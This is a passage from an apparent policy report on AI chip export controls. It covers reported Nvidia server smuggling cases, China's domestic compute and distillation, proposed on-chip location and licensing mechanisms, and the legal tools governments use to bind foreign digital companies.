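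The biggest case became public in March 2026, when prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three men for conspiring to ship "billions of dollars" worth of restricted servers to China (The Washington Times, 2026). The servers came from the California manufacturer Supermicro, and the accused include some of its employees. Prosecutors say that servers worth $2.5 billion went to a pass-through company, which placed orders at the defendants' direction. They explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China, all in April and May 2025, but allege that most of the company's orders ended up there. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the servers as having reached China.

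Later that month, prosecutors charged three other people with trying to buy 750 servers for about $170 million in the names of Thai companies. The attempt had failed by February 2024. According to The Daily Signal, Nvidia and Supermicro tipped off investigators. *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, in the trade publication CRN, quotes Nvidia calling this proof that "our due diligence process works well". The process did work against outsiders placing a suspicious order, but a company's checks are weaker against its own staff, whom prosecutors accuse in the $2.5 billion case. Most of these accusations have yet to come to trial.

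### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia. It is accused of sending chips on to China, which would be smuggling, and of secretly being a Chinese company. If the second accusation is true, its suppliers abroad would have needed licences from mid-November 2023, even for chips that never left Malaysia.

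The suspicion about ownership rests largely on timing. Chris McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) recounts events reported by The New York Times. In October 2023, the Commerce Department extended its controls to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Three weeks later, a holding company owned by Megaspeed executive Alice Huang transferred Megaspeed to a newly registered Singapore company. Four days after that, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers then and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then signed China's Alibaba as its main customer and raised billions of dollars to buy chips.

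Both Nvidia and the government had doubts about Megaspeed by mid-2025. Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026) reports that Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records that May, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June. According to McGuire, Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia chips through other companies. BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, seventeen months after Nvidia stopped its sales. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) mentions reports that Commerce had paused its investigation after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted BIS.

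Nobody has established how many of Megaspeed's chips reached China. The highest dollar figure comes from the news site The Information, which has reported more than $7 billion of Nvidia sales to China connected with Alice Huang. It is easy to confuse with other figures that count different things:

| Amount | Who gives it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than $7 billion | The Information | Nvidia chip sales to China connected with Alice Huang |
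| At least $4.6 billion | Press reports quoted by Epoch AI | Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed imported from 2023 to November 2025, containing at least 136,000 chips |
| About $1.7 billion | Epoch AI | The roughly 50,000 chips left over after Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites |
| $2.5 billion | US prosecutors | Servers in the Supermicro case, which prosecutors linked to Megaspeed in December 2026 |

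The 50,000 chips that Nvidia's inspectors did not find come closest to a measure of diversion, but Epoch AI says it is possible that none of them went to China.

Congress tried to get a number from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, in December 2026. Huang had resigned in November over his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), whom American officials suspect of spying for China, but he soon returned to the post. On 1 December he told House members in a prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. The senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee said that, after eleven hours of closed questioning, Huang accepted under oath that some Nvidia chips had gone to China. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen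 Huang hearing*).

He did not say in either session how many chips Megaspeed had received. House Republicans said he could not recall or did not know, and could not describe what checks Nvidia had made on the company. McGuire considers this number the most important thing the hearings were meant to establish. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he fails to appear on 17 December.

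Prosecutors then linked Megaspeed to the Supermicro case. The Justice Department announced the new charges on 8 December in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Prosecutors accuse Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, of conspiring to divert servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf, according to Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026) reports that Shao's company makes components for missile and radar systems.

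The new charges also suggest that Epoch AI may have counted some servers twice in its smuggling estimates. In April, it treated Megaspeed and the buyer in the Supermicro case as separate companies. Together they account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in its list of cases. If some of the same servers appear under both names, the total for known cases is too high.

### Who checks the buyers?

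BIS has few people who could have found the missing chips. It posts export control officers abroad to visit buyers and check whether goods are at their declared locations. In 2024 it had about a dozen of these officers worldwide, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia. Its entire budget was about $191 million, which also had to pay for licensing and domestic investigations. Megaspeed alone imported Nvidia hardware worth about 24 times that budget.

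Detection has therefore depended heavily on reporters and on the companies that sell the chips. The companies have the sales records, but they lose revenue whenever they turn a customer away. McGuire thinks the hearings showed the risk of leaving enforcement to the companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that, without something like know-your-customer checks, the government cannot know how China is using computing power or getting around the rules. The November 2026 rule requires cloud operators to run these checks, but BIS still needs staff to follow up on what the operators find.

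### What China can make for itself

Smuggling matters because China's own chip industry is still small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Huawei's 2026 output equals about 880,000 H100s in computing power, less than 4% of Nvidia's, which equals about 23 million. Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

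The tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory. About 750,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory. Another 430,000 use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled by the end of 2024 or smuggled in 2025, and about 80,000 use more recently smuggled memory. The remaining 240,000 or so use high-bandwidth memory made in China. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei has also relied on foreign factories for the processors themselves. A teardown of its best 2025 chip, the 910C, found parts made by TSMC.

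Huawei's 910C chip is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, so the company produced no more than about 600,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. Smugglers had probably brought slightly more than that into China by the end of the year.

The shortage is evident at one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the campus's computing power. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the rooftop cooling units, calculated how much heat these could remove, and from that estimated the power available to the computers. They then used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips were inside. Their estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times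 as much. The method is weakest at identifying the chips, because satellite images don't show them.

By 2028 the campus should reach about 141,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. China has plenty of electricity for such sites, so better access to chips would quickly increase its computing power.

### Why the models are only months behind

Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That sevenfold gap would put China about 17 months behind if training compute doubles every six months and the gap is the same for the largest training runs.

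The actual lag seems to be shorter. Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology, told a House committee in April 2026 that China's best models trailed the American frontier "by several months or more". As of December, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are still some months behind the strongest American systems. One of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3, set off what *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) described as a year's worth of Washington policy debate in a single news cycle.

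Chinese developers have narrowed the gap by using compute more efficiently and by renting chips abroad. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to chips rented abroad. The added delay would be about as long as the current gap. Replacing foreign chips with Chinese ones is also slow. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model.

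Export controls explain only part of China's shortage of computing power. Chan points out that Chinese AI companies, especially start-ups, also have less money than American ones. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Even without controls, China would probably still have less computing power than the United States.

### Distillation

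A developer can also save compute by learning from somebody else's model. In distillation, the developer sends a stronger model many questions or tasks, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer pays for the answers and a much smaller amount of training, because the stronger model's owner has already paid for the original training run and the failed experiments before it. The developer still needs a decent model to start from, and the copy usually falls short of the original.

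Distillation weakens any limit on compute because a model that learns from a stronger one can acquire a given ability with less computation of its own. It may therefore stay below a threshold that it would have crossed without that help. Chip controls do not prevent distillation, since the developer needs only customer access to the stronger model. Elbaum (2026) warns in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that adversaries do not need to break into military systems when they can learn from the public models those systems are built on.

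In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). How much this helped the companies is disputed. An American official quoted in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people who know the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

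Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. American companies can close the accounts of customers who break this rule, if they can identify them. A developer that depends on distillation needs someone else to have a stronger model, so the technique is better for catching up than for taking the lead.

### Can the gaps be closed?

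McGuire believes the United States can do much more to stop the leaks. He welcomes the November rule and the three bills before Congress, and wants investigators to check the records of Nvidia and all its customers to find out how many chips each data centre received. He also points out that the controls still allow Chinese-owned companies inside the United States to buy AI chips.

The smuggling figures partly support him. If two cases account for most of the known volume, closer supervision of a few server makers and cloud companies could stop much of the smuggling. Rhodium Group projects that the gap in computing power in 2027 would be twelvefold instead of sixfold if the United States enforced its rules on smuggling and remote access and withdrew the H200 licences. However, reporters in 2024 found between 70 and 100 sellers of restricted chips in China, many dealing in small numbers, and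 supervising a few large companies would not catch all of their suppliers. The government also banned Megaspeed seventeen months after Nvidia did, which shows that closing a gap in enforcement takes political will as well as information.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that "any single point of control will be circumvented". It cites smuggling, more efficient algorithms and DeepSeek's success with limited hardware. The evidence supports this claim if circumvention means that some chips get through and developers find ways to need fewer. But it does not show that the controls have stopped working, since China still has only about a seventh of America's computing power. Chatham House also cites the phone Huawei released in 2023 despite American restrictions. However, Epoch AI expects Huawei's manufacturer to stay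 at roughly the 5-nanometre level until at least the end of the decade, because it cannot buy the best lithography machines.

Chatham House proposes adding compute thresholds, identity checks for cloud customers, and limits on who may query advanced models and how much. The query limits could reduce distillation, but the other two measures still depend on knowing who has the chips.

Jensen Huang and others object that tighter controls push China to build its own chip industry and so destroy American influence over it. There is some evidence of this push. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). But Beijing pursues self-reliance even when American chips are available. After the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20, a weaker chip that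 Nvidia designed for China, the Chinese government restricted imports of it. The think tank IFP therefore expects sales of American chips to add to China's computing power but do little to slow its efforts to replace them.

Huawei already has more customers in China than it can supply, and it postponed selling its AI chips abroad for that reason, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. More demand cannot raise its output much while memory and chipmaking machines are scarce, and the controls restrict both. The objection becomes stronger over a longer period, since higher revenue pays for new factories. In Rhodium Group's projections with strict enforcement, the American lead in 2030 ranges from fivefold to seventeenfold, depending on how quickly Chinese production grows.

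Legal sales could undo the controls faster than smuggling. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considered a scenario in which the United States exported three million H200s to China in a year. An H200 performs as many operations per second as an H100, so these exports would provide more than four times the computing power of all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025, based on the median estimate.

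### Slowing a country and stopping a training run

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes export controls as a burden rather than an absolute barrier, and argues that they affect a whole industry more easily than a single training run. A country short of chips can still use many of them for one important model, but this leaves fewer for experiments, smaller companies and serving customers.

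That is a useful result for a government that wants to stay ahead. It may also help with safety indirectly. Anthropic and others argue, as Rhodium Group explains, that the United States can afford to slow its own AI developers only if something slows China's at the same time. But a ban on training above a certain size has to stop every such run, and even the computing power China already has would be enough to break one. Suppose that all the chips at Horinger worked on a single model at 40% of their peak speed:

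81,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (3.2 × 10^19) ≈ 3.1 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 36 days

Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so the chips might achieve only half that share of their peak, in which case the run would take ten weeks. Either way, a data centre with 7% of the capacity of the largest American one could pass the threshold in the American state laws within three months. Smuggled chips could do it too. Such a run would take under five months on 20,000 H100s, or 3% of the number that smugglers have probably brought into China.

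## Can chips prove where they are or limit what they do?

Export controls apply when a chip changes hands. Once a smuggler has it, BIS and its few officers abroad have to go and find it. Several proposals would put part of this work into the chip itself, by making it confirm its location, stop without permission, or report what it has computed. Ansari surveys 20 such mechanisms, some of which need no change to the chip, and rates each on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that working systems exist, and "near-term" that only engineering remains. "Requires R&D" means that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" that nobody has a clear way to build it. The four mechanisms most relevant to enforcement abroad are at different stages:

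| Mechanism | What it would do | What exists in 2026 | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Show how far a chip can be from a known server | Nvidia software in use; prototypes on H100 chips | Near-term in software; requires R&D for strong tamper resistance |
| Offline licensing | Slow or stop a chip when its permission expires | Circuit designs; a comparable paid lock on Intel processors | Requires R&D |
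| Cluster limit | Slow a chip's links to chips outside an approved group | Proposals only | Speculative if part of the chip |
| Workload attestation | Let a chip sign a statement about the program it ran | A commercial feature covering one H100 at a time | Requires R&D for training runs |

### Location from signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply must come from nearby. In a location check, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer installed, and returns it. The signature shows that this particular chip replied, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

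Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore receives a valid reply after 5 milliseconds. The signal had to go out and back, so it spent at most half that time travelling each way:

5 ms ÷ 2 × 200 km per ms = 500 km

The chip could be in Singapore, on Sumatra or in much of peninsular Malaysia, but not in mainland China. Even Hainan, the island off China's south coast, is nearly 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take almost 20 milliseconds. A smuggler could use a radio link, which is faster than fibre at about 300 km per millisecond, but that would only widen the circle to 750 km.

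Delays can make a chip seem farther away, never closer. Routers, cable detours, the time needed to compute the signature and deliberate pauses all lengthen the measured time. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner points out that a smuggler who adds delay only enlarges the area where the chip might be, which is itself suspicious. The method is weaker near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, a round trip of about 1.5 milliseconds, and ordinary network delays could hide that difference unless a server were nearby. Ansari cites an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough for a worldwide system, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years.

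All this assumes that the key stays inside the chip. Anyone who extracted it could use a small computer in Singapore to reply in place of a chip in Shanghai. The chip also has to be online, and one that doesn't reply may have failed, be running on a closed network, or be in China. A valid reply shows only where the chip was at that moment, not who was using it. A chip in Malaysia would pass every check while a Chinese company rented it to train a model, a practice that BIS restricted in November 2026.

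### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia announced a monitoring service for its customers' chips, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers install a small program on their servers, and Nvidia shows them the condition of all their chips, grouped by site. The location feature indicates the country where a chip is operating. It came first to the Blackwell generation and was optional, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses communication delays and server data and covers more than 100,000 chips. For comparison, Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000.

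*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia made the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States on 30 November 2026, the day before Jensen Huang's first session with Congress. The requirement could have caught a certified partner like Megaspeed if its chips had left their declared sites. It is less effective against resellers who have no dealings with Nvidia. Customers can also remove the software because it runs on their own machines, and Nvidia's main response would be to stop selling to them.

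Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang did say Nvidia had deployed it to help detect and prevent smuggling, but he added that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

Other companies and researchers have tried similar checks. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory location checks, says working prototypes exist on H100 chips. Google reportedly tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to protect against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

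### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring location checks for exports of advanced AI chips. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported in 2025 that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, wanted to require both tracking and a lock to keep unlicensed chips from starting up. The lock was later dropped, and *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that a draft of the Chip Security Act excludes consumer hardware and avoids mandatory kill switches. The draft left more intrusive measures, such as slowing a chip remotely, to a feasibility study.

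The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). It then went into the annual defence bill, which, as of 9 December, Congress was on track to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

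The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism must show reliably, as far as practicable, whether anyone has diverted the chip. If the defence bill passes in December with this wording, the deadline will fall in late 2027. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements by the company, and signals from the chip itself. The strictest would have a chip report its location when it comes online. Commerce may choose any one of these options, so the law might not require changes to the chips themselves.

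*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, points out a weakness in the inspection option. The act calls for "periodic" audits rather than unannounced ones, so an operator who knows the date can rearrange the stock beforehand. The act's supporters mostly base their case on BIS's lack of staff. FDD Action says the agency cannot keep up with smuggling unless technology helps companies detect and report it.

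### Permission that runs out

A location check alerts investigators that a chip is missing, but the chip still works. Offline licensing would make it useless to the smuggler. The chip counts down an allowance of use and stops at zero unless its owner loads a new licence. To get one, the owner sends the licensing authority a random number that the chip has just generated. The authority signs a licence containing that number, and the chip checks the signature against a key in its permanent memory. Because the number changes every time, the owner can't reuse an old licence. The chip doesn't have to go online, since the owner can copy the licence to it as a file.

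The most detailed design, by the researcher Petrie, spreads the lock across a chip in about 10,000 small circuits, each controlling a piece of logic that the chip needs. At 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once designers add protection against attackers who read secrets from a chip's power use or disrupt the chip with sudden voltage changes. A milder proposal in a RAND study would cut an expired chip to 1% of its performance. Intel already sells processors with features that stay locked until customers pay for them.

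If the allowance counted operations instead of hours, licences could help enforce a compute threshold. A run of 10^26 FLOP spread over 20,000 chips takes 5 × 10^21 operations on each, so an authority could license each chip for fewer. The owner could respond by using more chips, so the authority would have to add up the licences of everyone working together. It would also need to know whether the operations went into one large model or a thousand small ones. H100s have operation counters, but Nvidia made them for debugging, and an owner can get at them through the chip's firmware.

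Nobody has built a working prototype of a chip with such controls. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for leading chip companies to develop them, and another four years before enough of the world's chips have them. If work began now, enough chips would have the controls between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

### Limits on linking chips

A cluster limit would let each chip communicate at full speed with a fixed group of approved neighbours, but only very slowly with any other chip. This is meant to restrict training large models more than running them, because training takes far more linked chips. One proposal, which grew out of a BIS request for comments, would cap communication outside the group below 1 gigabyte per second, compared with about 900 for an H100's fastest links to its neighbours.

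The limit is attractive because a bank or hospital with a modest number of chips would not notice it. But no study has worked out what limit would prevent frontier training and still leave scientific supercomputers usable. Training methods are also changing in ways that make the limit less effective. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. In one case, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Those models are far smaller than frontier ones, and it is unclear whether the method would work for larger models. BIS has already abandoned a related control, the data-exchange criterion in its 2022 rule.

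External limits are easier. A government can restrict the size of a cluster through a building permit or a cloud contract. Ansari rates this as near-term, but it works only where the government has authority over the building.

### Signed statements about a training run

With workload attestation, a developer could prove that a training run stayed below a compute threshold, or that it left out a forbidden dataset, without handing over the model or its data. The program would run in a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that even the machine's owner cannot access. The chip would then sign a report on what ran there, using a key that the manufacturer fused into the chip.

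The H100 has the parts needed for attestation because cloud customers who share machines want to keep their data from one another and from the cloud company. But its protection covers one chip at a time, and a regulator checking a frontier training run would need attestation for the whole cluster. Nvidia has only suggested that a later generation will cover groups of chips.

Two research proposals try to get around this. In the simpler one, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, and a checker later repeats a few stretches of the training to see whether each copy leads to the next. Researchers have not yet found a version that is both secure and efficient for large models. The more ambitious one, FlexHEG, would put a second processor next to the AI chip in a sealed case to monitor all the instructions and data going in and out. If anyone opened the case, the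 device would erase its keys or permanently disable the chip. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, but expect strong physical security to take several years.

### Could the owner defeat the controls?

Most companies trying to avoid a rule would look for a weakness in the software. Signed firmware and similar protections, which high-end chips largely have already, can prevent many such attacks. A well-funded criminal group could extract keys with equipment that anyone can buy. A state laboratory could open the chip and rewire it with an ion beam.

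Physical attacks of this last kind must be repeated on every chip, so they are far too slow for a cluster of 20,000. Design flaws are more dangerous because an attack that exploits one works on every chip of the same type. Researchers found a series of these flaws in SGX, the trusted execution environment on Intel's processors. Ansari concludes that controls do not have to be unbreakable. They should make cheating more expensive than complying for companies and criminals, and ensure that cheating by states leaves traces an inspector can find later.

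### Objections to built-in controls

Nvidia's *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware* argues that attackers could also use any access created for the authorities. It cites the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. The comparison works well for licensing, because a thief with the authority's signing key could unlock every smuggled chip, and an attacker who blocked renewals could shut down lawful data centres. It is much less persuasive against location checks, which only return a signed number and cannot switch anything off. Nvidia itself distinguishes hardware controls from optional software that users control, though its own software is no longer optional for neoclouds.

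The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet the requirements. Trade groups also want the technology tested on a global scale before any mandate, but the CAIS Action Fund replies that such tests would require deploying it first. Foreign customers may still prefer chips that Washington cannot trace or turn off, and American companies would then lose sales. Those customers have few alternatives now because Huawei can't even meet demand in China, but they could have more by the early 2030s, when licensing might be ready.

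China already distrusts American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoors. This distrust matters little for export controls, since most chips with location checks are not supposed to reach China anyway. But it could reduce legal sales, such as those of the H200, and it would be a serious obstacle to any agreement that required China to use chips with American locks. FlexHEG's designers recommend open-source components for the security processor so that outsiders can examine them. Chinese engineers could then study the design, but they would also need assurance that the factory had followed it. Ansari considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture more dangerous than attacks on individual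 chips, because it affects the whole production run.

None of these mechanisms does much about chips already in use. Nvidia could add location software to H100s, but no smuggler would install it. This problem shrinks over time in one respect, because all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 probably amount to only about 3% of Nvidia's output for 2026. But those chips are enough for a training run above 10^26 FLOP, and will be for as long as they last. Huawei's chips would also lack these controls unless China agreed to add them.

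Most governments would also be giving another country power over their computers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that only 30 countries host public cloud regions with AI chips, and that nearly all of them depend on American designs. If Washington could refuse to renew licences, it could disable a foreign country's data centres during a trade dispute. The International Atomic Energy Agency, often the model for proposals on AI, has no power to switch off a reactor. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, therefore wants an international body to oversee chip-level controls.

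Cryptography could divide this power by making a chip require signatures from several governments, or from a majority of them, before it accepts a licence or starts a large training run. Under a majority rule, the United States could not shut down Brazil's chips without support from other governments, and Brazil would need such support to keep them running. Ansari rates shared control over training runs as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and proponents have not settled who should hold the keys or what a chip should do when a government does not respond.

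## How do governments make foreign digital companies obey?

Few governments can cut off a company's supply of chips, but any government can make it harder for a foreign company to do business with its residents. Governments used this market-access leverage on search engines, social networks and online shops long before anyone proposed rules for advanced AI. To use it, they need a law that covers the foreign company and a penalty that costs the company more than obeying would.

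### Which foreign companies does a law cover?

The effects principle lets a state regulate conduct abroad because of its effects at home. In 1993, the US Supreme Court considered whether the principle applies even when the other country permits the conduct. American states had accused foreign reinsurance companies, mainly in London, of conspiring to drive certain environmental insurance policies off the American market. The companies replied that their coordination was legal in Britain. As the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* recounts, the court rejected this defense five to four because British law allowed the coordination but did not require it, so the companies could have obeyed both countries.

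A company that operates in two countries usually has to follow the stricter law, unless one country requires what the other forbids. Governments can use such conflicts to shield their companies. An American appeals court dismissed price-fixing claims against Chinese companies because Chinese law had required them to coordinate their prices. The Transnational Litigation Blog considers that decision mistaken.

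The EU's version of the principle requires effects that are foreseeable, immediate and substantial. Competition Bulletin (2017) explains that the EU's highest court first accepted this "qualified effects test" in a case about the chipmaker Intel, although a lower EU court had already done so. The Commission had fined Intel €1.06 billion for paying computer makers to avoid processors from its rival AMD. Intel challenged the Commission's authority over its deals with Lenovo, a Chinese customer. Intel was an American company making processors in Taiwan, and it had concluded the deals in China, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Major victory for Intel as CJEU sends case back to General Court*.

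In *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument, though it sent the case back to the lower court on other grounds. It held that probable effects were enough, and that the Commission could consider Intel's strategy as a whole. Otherwise a company could divide a worldwide campaign into separate deals, each too small or too distant for the EU to regulate. Intel also warned that several authorities might punish it for the same conduct. This is a real possibility because the United States and China also use an effects approach.

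Article 3 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, sets a more specific test. The law covers any company whose use of personal data is connected with the activities of an office or other stable presence in the EU. One employee can be enough to count as a stable presence. A Chinese online shop that handles all its data in China is covered if it has a Berlin office marketing the shop to Europeans.

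Companies with no presence in the EU are covered if they offer goods or services to people there, even free of charge, or monitor their behaviour there. Lawyers call this the targeting test, because the company must be seeking these people out. A website that Europeans merely happen to be able to open does not qualify. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR* (2019) give examples:

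| Foreign business without an EU office | Does the GDPR apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish website that prints photo albums | Yes | It takes euros, offers French, Dutch and German, and delivers to several EU countries |
| American city-map app for tourists | Yes | It covers Paris and Rome, and tracks users there to show them advertisements |
| Australian news app, opened by a subscriber on holiday in Germany | No | The company offers it only to people in Australia |
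| Taiwanese bank with German citizens among its customers | No | The customers live in Taiwan, and the bank does not seek business in the EU |

A foreign company can thus stay outside the GDPR by not seeking European customers, but it then gives up their business.

### A local representative

A company that the GDPR covers only through the targeting test must appoint a representative in an EU country where some of the people whose data it uses are located. Public bodies are exempt, as are occasional, low-risk uses of data. The representative keeps a record of how the company uses personal data and answers regulators' questions. Regulators can also address orders and fines to the representative.

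An EU representative gives regulators somebody to contact, but does not guarantee that fines will be paid. The European Data Protection Board says the representative is liable only for its own duties, such as keeping a record of data processing, and not in the company's place. The representative may be a law firm that represents several foreign companies and holds none of their money. If the company has no bank account or property in the EU and refuses to pay, the regulator needs help from another country. In 2019 the Board said new forms of international cooperation on this were still under consideration.

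Some governments put more pressure on the local contact. India's 2021 internet rules require large social media companies to employ a compliance officer who lives in India and can personally face legal proceedings if the company neglects its duties. This gives a government more leverage over a foreign company, but the government can abuse it by threatening the employee to make the company remove lawful criticism.

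### Fines, orders and exclusion

A fixed fine large enough to deter Google would bankrupt a small company. European laws therefore set maximum fines as a share of annual revenue. They use worldwide revenue, partly because a multinational can move revenue between subsidiaries. EU competition law allows fines of up to 10%. The GDPR's ceiling is 4% or €20 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on illegal content and other risks on online platforms, allows up to 6% (Mak, 2026, *Transatlantic Perspectives on Digital Platform Governance and Competition Policy*).

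Basing fines on worldwide turnover makes them much larger for a company that earns most of its money outside the EU. If a quarter of its turnover comes from the EU, a fine of 10% of worldwide turnover equals 40% of its EU turnover for the year, which may exceed its profit there. But these are maximums, and regulators usually impose much less, as with Intel, whose fine was well below the limit.

Fines alone may not change what a company does. Brookings' *Crossing the regulatory Rubicon* describes the EU's earlier competition fines as "gnat bites" to wealthy companies. Regulators therefore also order companies to change their products or stop using certain data, and can add a penalty for each day of delay.

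A government's last resort is to exclude the company from its market. Under the Digital Services Act, a national court can temporarily restrict access to a service if a serious breach continues, causes serious harm and involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. Exclusion also hurts the people and businesses that use the service, so governments find it harder to exclude a popular company than an obscure one.

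### Cutting a company off through intermediaries

If a foreign company has no local staff or property, a government can target the local businesses that connect it to its customers. *Who Controls the Internet?*, a 2006 book by the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, describes this as one of the main ways governments control online activity from abroad. For example, police who can't reach an offshore casino can still reach the banks that issue its customers' credit cards. If the banks refuse the payments, the casino loses business even if nobody has found its owners.

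A government can order app stores to remove a company's app, payment firms to stop handling its money, and internet providers to block its website. None of these measures cuts the company off completely. People keep apps they have already installed, and can get around a blocked website with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. Blocking works best against a business that needs millions of ordinary customers, because most of them won't bother to get around it.

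The intermediaries need a reason to cooperate. A 2024 American law that sought to force the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok gave them one. App stores and hosting companies faced penalties of up to $5,000 for each American user they continued to serve. TikTok had about 170 million users in the United States, so the maximum penalty was $850 billion, which no app store would risk for one app.

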